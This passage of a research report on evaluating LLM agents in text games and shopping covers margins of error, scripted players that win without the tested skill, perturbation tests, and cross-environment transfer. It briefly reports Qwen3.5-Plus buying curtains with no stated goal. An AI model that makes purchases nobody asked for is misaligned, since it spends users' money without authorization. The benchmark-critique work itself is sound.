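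Even a real benefit from memory needn't come from better reasoning. In Minesweeper, the model writes its note while looking at the lost board, which shows the numbers it uncovered and the mine it hit. The mines are in the same places on the next attempt, so the model can reopen every cell it knows is safe, avoid the known mine and continue from there, which makes the puzzle easier. In one published note, the model recommends a cell because it touches no opened cell, then says it touches an opened cell showing a 2. A note with such faulty logic can still help if it lists safe cells.

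In Sokoban the agent can see the whole board, so a second attempt can only benefit from a better plan or a different guess. LaMer's gain is also smallest there, at 13.5 points. In WebShop, the failure message alone is useful, because the agent learns from it that its purchase did not meet the hidden requirements and that it should buy something else.

### How much a small test can tell

Most of these tests are small enough for chance to matter. If an agent solves a share p of n games, the usual 95% margin of error is

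± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a success rate of 90.8% on ALFWorld's 134 unseen games, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.908 × 0.092 ÷ 134), or about ±5 points. The true rate on such games could plausibly be between 86% and 96%. The table applies the formula to some other results, treating each as a single pass through the test.

| Test | Success rate | Margin | Value of one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 two-object games, unseen split | 79.2% | ±19 points | 5.9 points |
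| 60 games, GPT-4 with ReAct | 23.3% | ±11 points | 1.7 points |
| 128 WebShop episodes, Qwen3.5-397B | 17.2% | ±7 points | 0.8 points |
| 134 games, unseen split | 90.8% | ±5 points | 0.7 points |
| 500 WebShop instructions | 45.7% | ±4 points | 0.2 points |

Results for single task types deserve particular caution, since winning or losing one two-object game moves that rate by six points.

The formula assumes that episodes are independent, but they often aren't. Dupty and colleagues' 128 unseen-room episodes covered 74 different games. If an agent always won or always lost a given game, the repeats would add no information, and the margin for their GiGPO agent's 82.8% would be about ±9 points instead of ±7. The unseen games also share four rooms, so an object that is hard to find in one room can make the agent fail several games, which increases the true uncertainty further.

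Two agents that play the same games can be compared more precisely, because only the games on which their results differ matter. Suppose that, out of 134 games, one agent wins eight that the other loses and loses two that the other wins, which gives it a lead of 4.5 points. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of those ten games, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. A lead of four or five points is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. Researchers can make this calculation only if they keep the result of every game, not just the total.

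### Spread over training runs

The "±1.3" that Feng and colleagues print beside 90.8% shows how much the result varied across three training runs. Each run used a different random seed, a number that determines which tasks the agent practises on and which actions it tries. The spread does not measure how the agents would do on other games, because all three could share a weakness that the test games don't expose.

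In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter agent solved 100.0 ± 0.0% of heating games over three training runs. The ± 0.0 means only that the three runs had the same score. If the test had 13 heating games, as their results for Qwen3.5-397B suggest, an agent that fails one heating game in ten would still have about a 25% chance of solving them all.

Three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. Feng and colleagues report 77.6 ± 5.2% for GRPO. If 5.2 is the standard deviation, the 95% range for GRPO's average over many training runs is about ±13 points, compared with about ±3 for GiGPO.

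A large test set doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The percentages in Jiang and colleagues' paper are consistent with a test of 512 episodes, which would put the margin of error for LaMer's 74.4% in Minesweeper at about ±4 points. But the paper gives one figure per method, with no spread over seeds. Its first-attempt results in Sokoban, 42.4% for LaMer and 41.6% for GiGPO, are too close to rank the two methods. LaMer's 14-point lead over GiGPO with memory in Minesweeper is much more reliable, and results from a second model support the general pattern. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Minesweeper, LaMer rose from 47.7% to 65.6% over three attempts, while GiGPO, this time without memory, rose only from 39.1% to 42.2%.

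## High scores without the skill: scripted players and altered games

A high ALFWorld score would be strong evidence of searching and planning if no player could get one without those skills. Zhimei Chen and Mu Chen tested this in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (November 2026) with a short program that contains no language model. The program won all 134 games in unseen rooms. They then altered the games in ways that defeat such a program and had six language models play them.

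### A script that wins by routine

The script, called Patrol, works like this:

1. From the training games, it counts how often each kind of object lies in each kind of place, such as bowls in cabinets.
2. In a new game, it ranks the places in the room by these counts for the object it needs.
3. It goes to the highest-ranked place it has not yet visited, opens it if it is closed, and checks whether the object is there. If not, it repeats this step.
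4. Once it finds the object, it takes it and runs a fixed routine for the type of task. For a cleaning task, it goes to the sink, cleans the object, carries it to its destination and puts it down.

In one unseen game, the goal is "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet". The script tries cabinet 6, then cabinet 5, and finds a bowl in cabinet 4. It takes the bowl, cleans it and puts it away, finishing in ten steps. At each stop, it uses the observation only to check whether a bowl is there.

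The script needed an average of 9.7 of the 50 allowed steps in unseen rooms. In seen rooms it won 138 of 140 games and ran out of steps in the other two. One required a ladle that was on the dining table, which the counts ranked behind 27 cabinets. In the other, the missing CDs were on a desk in the same spot as a drawer where the script was already standing. The game answered "go to desk 1" with "Nothing happens", and the script never looked at the desk, though a player who paid attention to the message might have tried something else.

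ALFWorld's own expert program does worse, with 90.3% in unseen rooms and 83.6% in seen ones.

This is a problem for task validity, since a player without the ability being tested should fail. ALFWorld does not require an agent to keep track of what its actions did or to plan for the particular room. Chen and Chen overstate this slightly when they call the game solvable "open-loop", meaning without reacting to events, because the script does react when the object appears. The script's table of counts also contains real knowledge about where people keep things, although a table is enough only because the test rooms are arranged much like the training rooms.

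The script's success also does not show that any language model follows a similar routine. A child who passes a multiplication test may well be multiplying, even though a lookup table could pass it too. To find out how a particular agent plays, researchers have to change the game so that the routine and the skill lead to different results.

### The action list gives the object away

When the player in the bowl game reaches cabinet 4, the action list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4". The list has no such entry at cabinets 5 and 6. The command appears exactly when the observation mentions a bowl, so the list contains the one fact the script needs, which is whether a bowl is there.

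Chen and Chen confirmed this with a second version of the script that ignores the observation and looks only for a "take" command in the list. It also won all 134 unseen games. They then added decoys, so the list offered a "take" command for the target object at every place in the room. The second version tried to take the object at the wrong place and carried on without it. Its success rate fell to 18.7%, and it won none of the heating or two-object games. The original script, which looks for the object in the observation, still won every game.

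Researchers knew about this kind of leak before language models dominated the field. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, pointed out that an action list containing "unlock box" reveals that there is a locked box. They trained a small neural network on 12 text adventure games with such lists, then replaced every observation and command with an arbitrary code. The network scored about as well with the codes (25% of the available points on average) as with the real text (21%). Because it was tested on the same games it trained on, it could memorize which code to choose in each situation. An ALFWorld agent faces new rooms and can't rely on memory as much, but with the action list it may not need to understand much of the observation either.

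### What trained agents do when the game changes

The six language models are two untrained Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and four agents that other researchers had trained from them by reinforcement learning. All six received the action list and could see their last two steps, as in the trained agents' original harness. Chen and Chen altered the games in these ways:

- **Observations emptied:** the prompt contains no observations, but the action list is correct.
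- **Decoys:** the list offers the target object everywhere, but the observations are correct.
- **Silent failures:** each valid command that handles an object has a 30% chance of doing nothing.
- **Hint:** the task description names a place where the object is (true hint) or is not (false hint).

The table gives success rates in unseen rooms.

| Agent | Standard | Decoys | Observations emptied | Emptied and decoys | Silent failures | False hint | True hint |
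|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| 1.5B, PPO | 50.7% | 42.5% | 25.4% | 9.7% | 41.8% | 34.3% | 73.9% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 60.5% | 49.3% | 18.7% | 6.7% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 77.6% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 79.1% | 61.2% | 52.2% | 25.4% | 67.2% | 61.9% | 91.8% |
| 7B, untrained | 18.7% | 19.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 10.4% | 3.0% | 36.6% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 91.8% | 83.6% | 74.6% | 23.9% | 87.3% | 64.9% | 99.3% |

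The strongest agent, GiGPO-7B, still won three-quarters of its games with every observation emptied, but it could still learn from the list which doors it could open and where the object was. It won 83.6% with its observations intact and decoys in the list, so it did not depend on a reliable list either. With both empty observations and decoys, it won only 23.9%, close to the script's 18.7% with decoys. Even a perfect player would struggle with both changes, because it would have to try "take" at each place and infer from the next list whether it was holding anything.

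The difference between the agent and the script is clearer when actions fail silently. The script won only 33.6% of these games because it never checks whether its actions worked. In a cleaning game, it must take, clean and put down the object, and the chance that all three commands work is 0.7³, or about 34%. The script won 29% of the cleaning games. GiGPO-7B lost only six more games than usual out of 134, so it can't have been following a fixed routine regardless of what happened.

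The false hint lowered performance more. GiGPO-7B went to the named place first in every unseen game, which is reasonable for an agent that follows instructions and should waste only a step or two, yet it won 36 fewer games. The harness may be part of the cause. It keeps the false hint in the task description throughout the game but shows the agent only its last two steps, so the agent may go back to the named place once its earlier search is no longer visible.

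### Measuring the response to one changed fact

A whole game mixes many decisions, so Chen and Chen also tested single ones. They took 1,376 situations from games the expert had won and changed one fact in each:

- They added the target object at a place where the expert had moved on.
- They removed the object from a place where the expert had taken it.
- They replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens".
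- They showed a closed container as open and empty.

Each change should make a certain action A more likely or less likely. The responsiveness to a change is

R = σ × [P(A | changed prompt) − P(A | original prompt)]

where P is the probability that the agent chooses A, and σ is +1 if the change should make A more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. Suppose an agent at an empty cabinet never tries to take a bowl. The researchers add a bowl, and the agent now takes it in six of eight samples. Its responsiveness is 0.75. A value of 1 means that the agent always follows the change, and 0 means that the change makes no difference.

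The researchers made each change in the observation alone, in the action list alone, or in both. The table shows averages over all four kinds of change, except in the last column, which shows the result for false failure reports alone.

| Agent | Observation changed | List changed | Both changed | False failure report, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
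| 1.5B, PPO | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

GiGPO-7B relies more on the observation, while the smaller GiGPO agent relies more on the list. This difference is not visible in their success rates. A low value in the first two columns is not necessarily a fault, because an agent has good reason to hesitate when the observation mentions a bowl but the list has no action for taking it.

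The third column is the fairest because the two sources agree there. It shows that training made the agents more sensitive to what they observe, whatever routines they also learned. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the responsiveness of the 7B model, from 0.32 to 0.69, and more than tripled that of the 1.5B model trained with GiGPO.

### Ignored failure messages

The exception is the outcome of the agents' own actions. When the prompt showed a successful action as failed, every agent except the one trained with GRPO mostly carried on as if it had worked. The same happened in complete games with real failures, where GiGPO-7B immediately repeated the failed command in only 13 of 403 cases.

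GiGPO-7B usually found out later that an action had failed. An agent whose "take bowl" has failed can walk to the sink, but cleaning a bowl won't be on the list of actions there, so it has to go back. These detours added an average of 7.4 steps per game. Adding a single rule to the script, to repeat any action answered with "Nothing happens", raised its score from 33.6% back to 100% and added less than two steps.

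Training may have taught the agents not to retry. In the ordinary game, a valid command always works, so "Nothing happens" normally means the command was wrong and repeating it is pointless. Dupty and colleagues show another GiGPO agent with the opposite problem, repeating an invalid command until it ran out of steps. Of this agent's steps, 45.3% repeated an earlier action or observation, and their penalty for repeated observations cut this to 11.5%. In a separate comparison after shorter training, agents trained with the penalty also followed a failed command with a valid one more often (64% of the time in unseen rooms, compared with 51% without it). Training can therefore fix at least part of the weakness.

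Responsiveness measures only what an agent does, and an agent that carries on after a failure message may still have registered it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of text grid worlds, estimates agents' beliefs separately from their actions. It concludes that some failures come from how an agent turns information into action, not from missing information.

Failure messages can also hurt performance by accumulating in the prompt. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B succeeds less often in ALFWorld games where invalid actions and error messages fill more of the history. Harder games also produce more errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the messages are the cause.

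### Lack of skill or lack of practice?

Chen and Chen acknowledge that an agent can fail an altered game because it lacks a skill or because it has never seen anything like the alteration. None of their agents had trained with decoys, emptied observations or commands that fail at random. They suggest training a control agent on altered games, which would help tell the two explanations apart.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on solved Sokoban puzzles in which the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then tested the models on puzzles where the prompt required the numbers 1 to 4 instead. After enough training, success on these puzzles fell to nearly zero, which could look like proof that the models had never learned to solve Sokoban.

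The researchers then built a "fake" version in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The models succeeded almost as often as on ordinary puzzles. They could still solve the puzzles as well as before, but they now ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. When Lin and colleagues used four random words for the moves in each training example, the models learned to follow the prompt and did much better with unfamiliar names.

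Renamed commands also hurt fine-tuned ALFWorld agents. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, changed "go to" to "navigate to", for example, and explained every new command in the prompt. They tested Qwen3-14B before and after fine-tuning on example episodes:

| Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 50.5% | 49% | 45% |
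| After fine-tuning | 55% | 44% | 36% |

Fine-tuning improved performance with the original command names but reduced it with both sets of new names. Agents kept writing "go to" even after repeated messages that the command was invalid. As in the Sokoban experiment, the result shows that what the agents had learned depended on particular words, but not that they had forgotten how to do household tasks.

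For the same reason, the 17 points that GiGPO-7B lost without observations don't measure exactly how much it used them. An unfamiliar, half-empty prompt could lower its score by itself. Success in an altered game is easier to interpret. When GiGPO-7B wins with decoys in the list, it must be getting the object's location from somewhere other than the list.

The experiment is also small, covering six models from one family, none with more than seven billion parameters, and each played every game once. GiGPO-7B's six extra losses under silent failures could be partly chance, but the 91 extra losses with both sources degraded are too many to explain that way. Larger models, and agents trained without the action list, might respond differently. Chen and Chen could not test their agents' perception by removing the list, because no agent won a game without it. GiGPO-7B, for instance, wrote "coffee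 table 1" where the game requires "coffeetable 1".

### Other evidence that agents ignore their input

Several other studies find agents acting without using information in the prompt, though each concerns a different kind of information.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, examined the reasoning that agents write before they act. They describe "template collapse", in which an agent's reasoning looks varied but is much the same whatever the situation. They split the variety of the reasoning, Z, into two parts:

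H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) is how much the reasoning Z varies when the model sees the same prompt X several times. The mutual information I(X; Z) is how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt it came from. Researchers often monitor only the first during training. RAGEN-2 estimated the second by checking whether reasoning was more likely under its own prompt than under the others in the batch. With 64 prompts, pure boilerplate would be matched to the right prompt only 1.6% of the time.

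As they trained a three-billion-parameter model, this matching score fell before the success rate did, while the reasoning still looked varied. They blame tasks on which all attempts earn nearly the same reward. The model learns little from these tasks about how to solve them, so the general-purpose terms in the training formula, which push the model the same way on every prompt, dominate the training. Leaving these tasks out raised the best Sokoban success rate from 12.9% to 28.9%.

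The best mutual-information measure tested had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with success, so generic reasoning is not a reliable sign of failure. An agent can write the same phrases at every step and still choose its actions well.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, stopped episodes partway through, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the model that it could either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, acted without asking in 81.3% of its ALFWorld responses and 94.6% of its WebShop responses. On ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when its recent steps suggested what to do next, but only 28.9% of the time when they left the choice open.

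Acting without a stated goal is sometimes harmless. Opening a cabinet commits the agent to nothing, and earlier steps can give a fair idea of what the user wants. A purchase does commit it, yet Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no stated goal, reasoned that it must have selected grey curtains for a reason, and bought them.

In a related test, Liu and colleagues shortened ALFWorld goals to keywords, such as "kettle shelf" for "put a kettle in the shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol won 94.7% of games with the full goals and 94.0% with the keywords when it had no way to ask for clarification. Guessing the meaning was the right choice, and the result mainly shows that an ALFWorld agent needs little of the goal's wording.

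Their more worrying finding is that training can make models less sensitive to the goal. They took a recorded situation and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. Qwen3-8B chose that action in 0.6% of responses before fine-tuning on ALFWorld and 14.3% afterwards. For Ministral-8B, the rate rose from 6.0% to 55.0%. One agent, which had learned to restate its task before acting, correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Most of the models still adjusted to the new task more often than not.

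In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed solutions where agents could find them in three tests of computer work, none of which is among the four environments in this report. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, they put a file with the full solution in the agent's folder. Agents saw the file in about 80% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, gpt-oss-120b saw a command described as returning the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.5%.

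A second language model examined the agents' reasoning in runs where they left the solution alone. It found no case in which the agent suspected a trap and only a few in which the agent preferred to do its own work. In most cases, the reasoning didn't mention the solution or mentioned it only in passing. An agent's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced it, but Engländer and colleagues also found that reminding agents to reflect on what they had seen raised use of the file from 37% to 53%. Still, ignoring an answer that wouldn't normally be there is a different failure from ignoring the contents of a cabinet.

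### Checks for WebShop, Sokoban and Minesweeper

WebShop already has a scripted player, the rule that buys the first search result. Researchers who use the 1,000-product shop could run the same rule there, since its score in the full shop is weak evidence of how hard the small one is.

Renaming the buttons is another simple check. When Gu and colleagues changed "click" to "press" and gave the search command a new name, the score of AgentLM-14B, an older fine-tuned model, fell from 61.2 to 4.4. A newer fine-tuned model, Qwen3-14B, fell only from 88.9 to 84.0. Synonyms seem fairer than meaningless symbols, which also reduced the score of GPT-5-mini, a model without such fine-tuning, from 36.2 to 1.3. Researchers can also do as Liu and colleagues did and keep the product page but change one detail of the instruction, such as blue to red; an agent that still selects blue is not using the instruction.

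For Sokoban, a scripted player that pushes the nearest box towards a target without looking ahead would be more useful than an ordinary search program, which does plan. The simpler player's success rate would show how many boards can be solved without planning. Researchers can rename the moves, as Lin and colleagues did, or change the characters that stand for walls and boxes, as in *ProAct* (2026), but neither change tests planning directly. Pairs of boards that differ by a single wall could test planning if the obvious first push solves one board and causes a deadlock on the other.

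A scripted Minesweeper player could use one number at a time and guess whenever no single number proves a cell safe. Its win rate on 6×6 boards with three mines would show how often an agent has to combine clues. Researchers could also easily test whether an agent responds to the numbers. They could use a solver to find a cell that is certainly safe, then change the visible numbers so that the same cell must be a mine. An agent that reasons from the numbers should stop opening that cell.

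## Whether success carries over to other environments

An agent that has learned to plan, explore or recover from mistakes in one environment should be able to do at least some of this in another. If it can't, its success rate mainly measures how well it does in that one environment. New rooms in ALFWorld and new shopping instructions in WebShop don't test whether skills carry over, because the rules, the commands and the kind of task stay the same.

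Researchers have used two methods to study whether success carries over. To measure transfer, they train a model in one environment and test it in others. To measure agreement, they run many models in several environments and check whether the same models do well in all of them. Transfer is the more direct test of what training teaches, since the same models may do well in every environment because large, recent models are better than small, old ones at nearly everything.

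### Training in one environment, testing in five

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested every resulting agent in all five. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items) and BabyAI (moving around a small grid world). The scores are averages over eight attempts per task, each limited to 20 turns. WebShop and BabyAI give partial rewards, so their scores are probably not strict success rates.

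| Model | Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Untrained | 15.3 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 61.8 |
| 3B | WebShop | 87.9 | 25.8 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 70.9 |
| 3B | SearchQA | 23.0 | 41.8 | 22.8 | 12.1 | 65.7 |
| 3B | TextCraft | 14.5 | 22.2 | 73.9 | 11.0 | 63.7 |
| 3B | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 91.8 | 64.7 |
| 3B | BabyAI | 28.4 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 86.6 |
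| 7B | Untrained | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| 7B | WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| 7B | SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| 7B | TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| 7B | ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| 7B | BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

In the environment where it trained, the smaller model gained about 51 points on average and the larger one about 41. Both gained an average of just over three points in the other environments.

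Of the 40 scores in environments where the agent had not trained, 28 rose, including seven of eight after WebShop training and six of eight after ALFWorld training. All 16 of these scores on TextCraft and BabyAI rose, compared with 12 of 24 on the other three environments. Xi and colleagues suggest that TextCraft and BabyAI need less background knowledge. They blame the poor transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA on strict checking and sparse feedback, such as ALFWorld's uninformative "Nothing happens" message.

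The largest gain came from training on SearchQA, which raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pastes the whole instruction into the search box, while the SearchQA agent searches for the key details and finds the right product. Both environments reward good search queries, so the agent seems to have carried over a real but fairly specific skill.

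Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect on the 7B model, cutting its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The researchers think the agent came to depend on BabyAI's action list, which WebShop lacked in this study. However, the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. ALFWorld also had no action list, but there the 3B model got worse and the 7B model got slightly better. Dependence on the list can't easily explain these mixed results.

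The harm to the 7B model seems to be more than chance. After further training in BabyAI, the TextCraft agent's WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0 and the ALFWorld agent's fell from 34.3 to 25.7, while the SearchQA agent's fell by less than three points. An agent that had already trained on WebShop lost almost nothing, so BabyAI training did not erase shopping skills the agent had practised directly.

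Training on several environments in turn often worked well. After training on TextCraft, the WebShop agent scored 82.5 there and still scored about 86 on WebShop. This shows that one model can learn both environments, which is useful for anyone building an agent for several known tasks, but it doesn't show that learning one helps with the other.

### When training lowers scores elsewhere

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, one-box Sokoban or ScienceWorld and tested it in the others, where performance mostly fell. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so they first prepared two starting models. They trained one with 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop and the other on example episodes from ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop.

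| Starting model | Further training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief WebShop training | None | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Brief WebShop training | ALFWorld | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% | – |
| Brief WebShop training | WebShop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% | – |
| Brief WebShop training | Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% | – |
| Example episodes | None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
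| Example episodes | ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Example episodes | WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Example episodes | Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| Example episodes | ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Of the 18 results outside the training environment, 16 are below the starting model's, and the two gains are 1.5 points or less. (Elsewhere in the paper, the WebShop results after ALFWorld training are 10.8% and 17.8%, which would make those losses larger.)

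The preparation probably explains part of the disagreement with Xi and colleagues. A model that has just learned the basics of WebShop can forget them when it trains on something else, but Xi and colleagues' models were untrained and had no recent practice to forget. This does not explain why further WebShop training cut ALFWorld success from 25.8% to 10.8% in the model with brief WebShop training, which had not practised ALFWorld.

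Improving at Sokoban did not consistently help a model in other environments. Liu and colleagues doubled the length of Sokoban training for the model that had learned from examples, which raised its Sokoban success rate from about 50% to over 80%. Its success rate rose from 34.0% to 36.9% on WebShop but fell from 20.0% to 17.5% on ALFWorld and from 13.0% to 9.7% on ScienceWorld. These mixed results suggest that the Sokoban gain did not reflect better general planning ability.

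Another experiment shows that an agent with a higher success rate in one environment can do much worse in another. The researchers trained some agents to write an action directly, without reasoning first. Of the ALFWorld agents that started from the model with brief WebShop training, the one without reasoning solved 77.0% of ALFWorld games, compared with 73.0% for the one with reasoning. In WebShop, the agent without reasoning succeeded only 0.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the one with reasoning.

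Liu and colleagues also found that training on ScienceWorld did the least damage to performance in other environments, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. They link this order to the amount of text the agent has to read and to "planning complexity". They point out that realism doesn't explain it, since Sokoban did better than the more realistic ALFWorld.

The evidence for planning complexity is weak. The measure is the average length of an episode, with every failure counted as 50 steps. The starting model failed about 86% of Sokoban puzzles, so failures account for about 43 of the 44.0 steps in Sokoban's average. The measure mostly reflects how often the model failed, which doesn't necessarily depend on how much planning the task requires.

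They tested the other property directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to about half of the training episodes. This improved 11 of the 15 results outside the training environment. For example, WebShop success after ALFWorld training was 23.8% with the added details and 15.2% without them. But only one of the 15 results was better than the starting model's, so the added details mainly limited how much performance fell.

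### From puzzles to chores and shopping

In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of transfer from the puzzle games. They trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, Minesweeper or Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles to clear a path for a red car, and then tested each agent on ALFWorld and WebShop without further training.

Their method uses a solver, a program that can calculate how much work remains from any position. If N(s) is the smallest number of actions needed to finish from position s, a move earns

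N(s_t) − N(s_{t+1})

Suppose a Sokoban board is eight moves from its solution. A move that reduces the distance to seven earns +1, a move that makes no progress earns 0, and a push into a deadlock earns −8. Training scales these rewards and adds them to GRPO's usual comparison between whole attempts, so a bad push can count against the agent even in an episode it wins.

The table gives the results after training on each game. For ALFWorld, the agents saw the action list and played in the seen split, although its rooms were new to them. Each figure for a trained agent is an average over three training runs.

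| Method | ALFWorld, after Sokoban | ALFWorld, after Minesweeper | ALFWorld, after Rush Hour | WebShop, after Sokoban | WebShop, after Minesweeper | WebShop, after Rush Hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.5% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 20.4% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| GSPO | 34.2% | 22.0% | 40.0% | 18.0% | 13.1% | 20.9% |
| DAPO | 37.3% | 35.2% | 18.6% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 13.6% |
| GiGPO | 35.6% | 24.9% | 32.1% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 16.4% |
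| CAST | 38.4% | 33.9% | 41.4% | 23.2% | 25.1% | 19.7% |

The untrained model solved 30.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 18.8% of WebShop tasks. Agents trained with CAST beat it in all six comparisons, by an average of 7.7 percentage points on ALFWorld and 3.9 on WebShop. Agents trained with the other methods scored about the same as the untrained model on average, although they had also become much better at the games used in training. GRPO, for example, raised success on Rush Hour from 1.1% to 53.8%, but the resulting agent did slightly worse than the untrained model on both ALFWorld and WebShop.

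Game success therefore predicted transfer poorly. The agent trained on Rush Hour with GSPO, another standard algorithm, won fewer than half as many games as the GRPO agent (24.8%) but did much better on ALFWorld.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of CAST with an instruction to buy a walnut sofa table for less than $260. The untrained model opens and buys a brown table because it misreads a tip in its prompt as forbidding another search. The Sokoban-trained agent rejects its first candidate, searches again, finds a table with a walnut option, and buys it in walnut.

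The researchers think this shows the planning discipline that Sokoban requires. The agent recovers from a poor choice and checks the colour before an irreversible step, but the comparison also depends on a misread tip. After selecting walnut, the trained agent concludes that the click changed nothing and buys the table as the "best available option", apparently without realizing that it has met the requirement. A single purchase also can't show how often the agent checks its choices.

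### Planning or the answer format?

An agent can also improve in a new environment because it has learned the reply format. In the CAST experiment, the games, ALFWorld and WebShop all required the model to end each reply with one action in a marked block. A model that makes fewer formatting mistakes after training will waste fewer turns in all of them, even if it plans no better.

The other methods in the CAST experiment used the same format without a similar gain, which counts against this explanation. But CAST may teach the format better than they do. An invalid reply leaves the board unchanged, so it earns no credit from the solver, while ordinary GRPO rewards every reply in a winning episode, including invalid ones. Researchers could compare how often the agents gave invalid replies before and after training. They could also train a control agent on a trivial task with the same reply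 format. If that agent improved as much on ALFWorld as the CAST agent did, planning would not be needed to explain the gain.

In *Cross-Environment Neural Reranking for Sample-Efficient Action Selection in Text-Based Agents*, Shao (2026) trained a 184-million-parameter model to pick an expert's action from an average of about nine candidates, so it never had to write a command in the required format. Training on ALFWorld raised its rate of correct choices there by 35.7 percentage points over a random order, but lowered it by 0.9 points on WebShop. Training on WebShop raised the rate on ALFWorld by 9.7 points. These results suggest that little carries over once format no longer matters, although such a small model may lack abilities that a larger one could reuse.

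### The newest models on text games

Checking whether scores in different environments agree requires running many models in the same harness. Cui and colleagues did this with TALES, testing 76 model configurations on five families of games. Four are synthetic: TextWorld cooking games, a varied set called TextWorldExpress, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The fifth, Jericho, contains 54 text adventures that people wrote for others to enjoy, including *Zork*. The table shows the average percentage of available points that selected models earned within 100 steps.

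| Model | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | 24.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | – | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 16.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 86.9 | 14.4 |
| o1 | 97.8 | 70.2 | 28.3 | 80.1 | 10.3 |
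| Grok 4.3 | 96.4 | 61.1 | 96.7 | 83.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 45.6 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0.7 |
| Published solution | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.2 |

The best models score close to the maximum on the synthetic games, but none reaches 25% on the human-written Jericho games. Part of the reason is the step limit, since even a player who follows a published solution gets only 58.2% of the Jericho points in 100 steps. The models have improved a good deal on these games, but a gap remains even with 500 steps. GPT-6 Astra reached 66.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 57.0%, compared with 95.8% for the published solutions. In 21 games, a published solution earns full marks within 500 steps, but GPT-6 Astra never did in five attempts.

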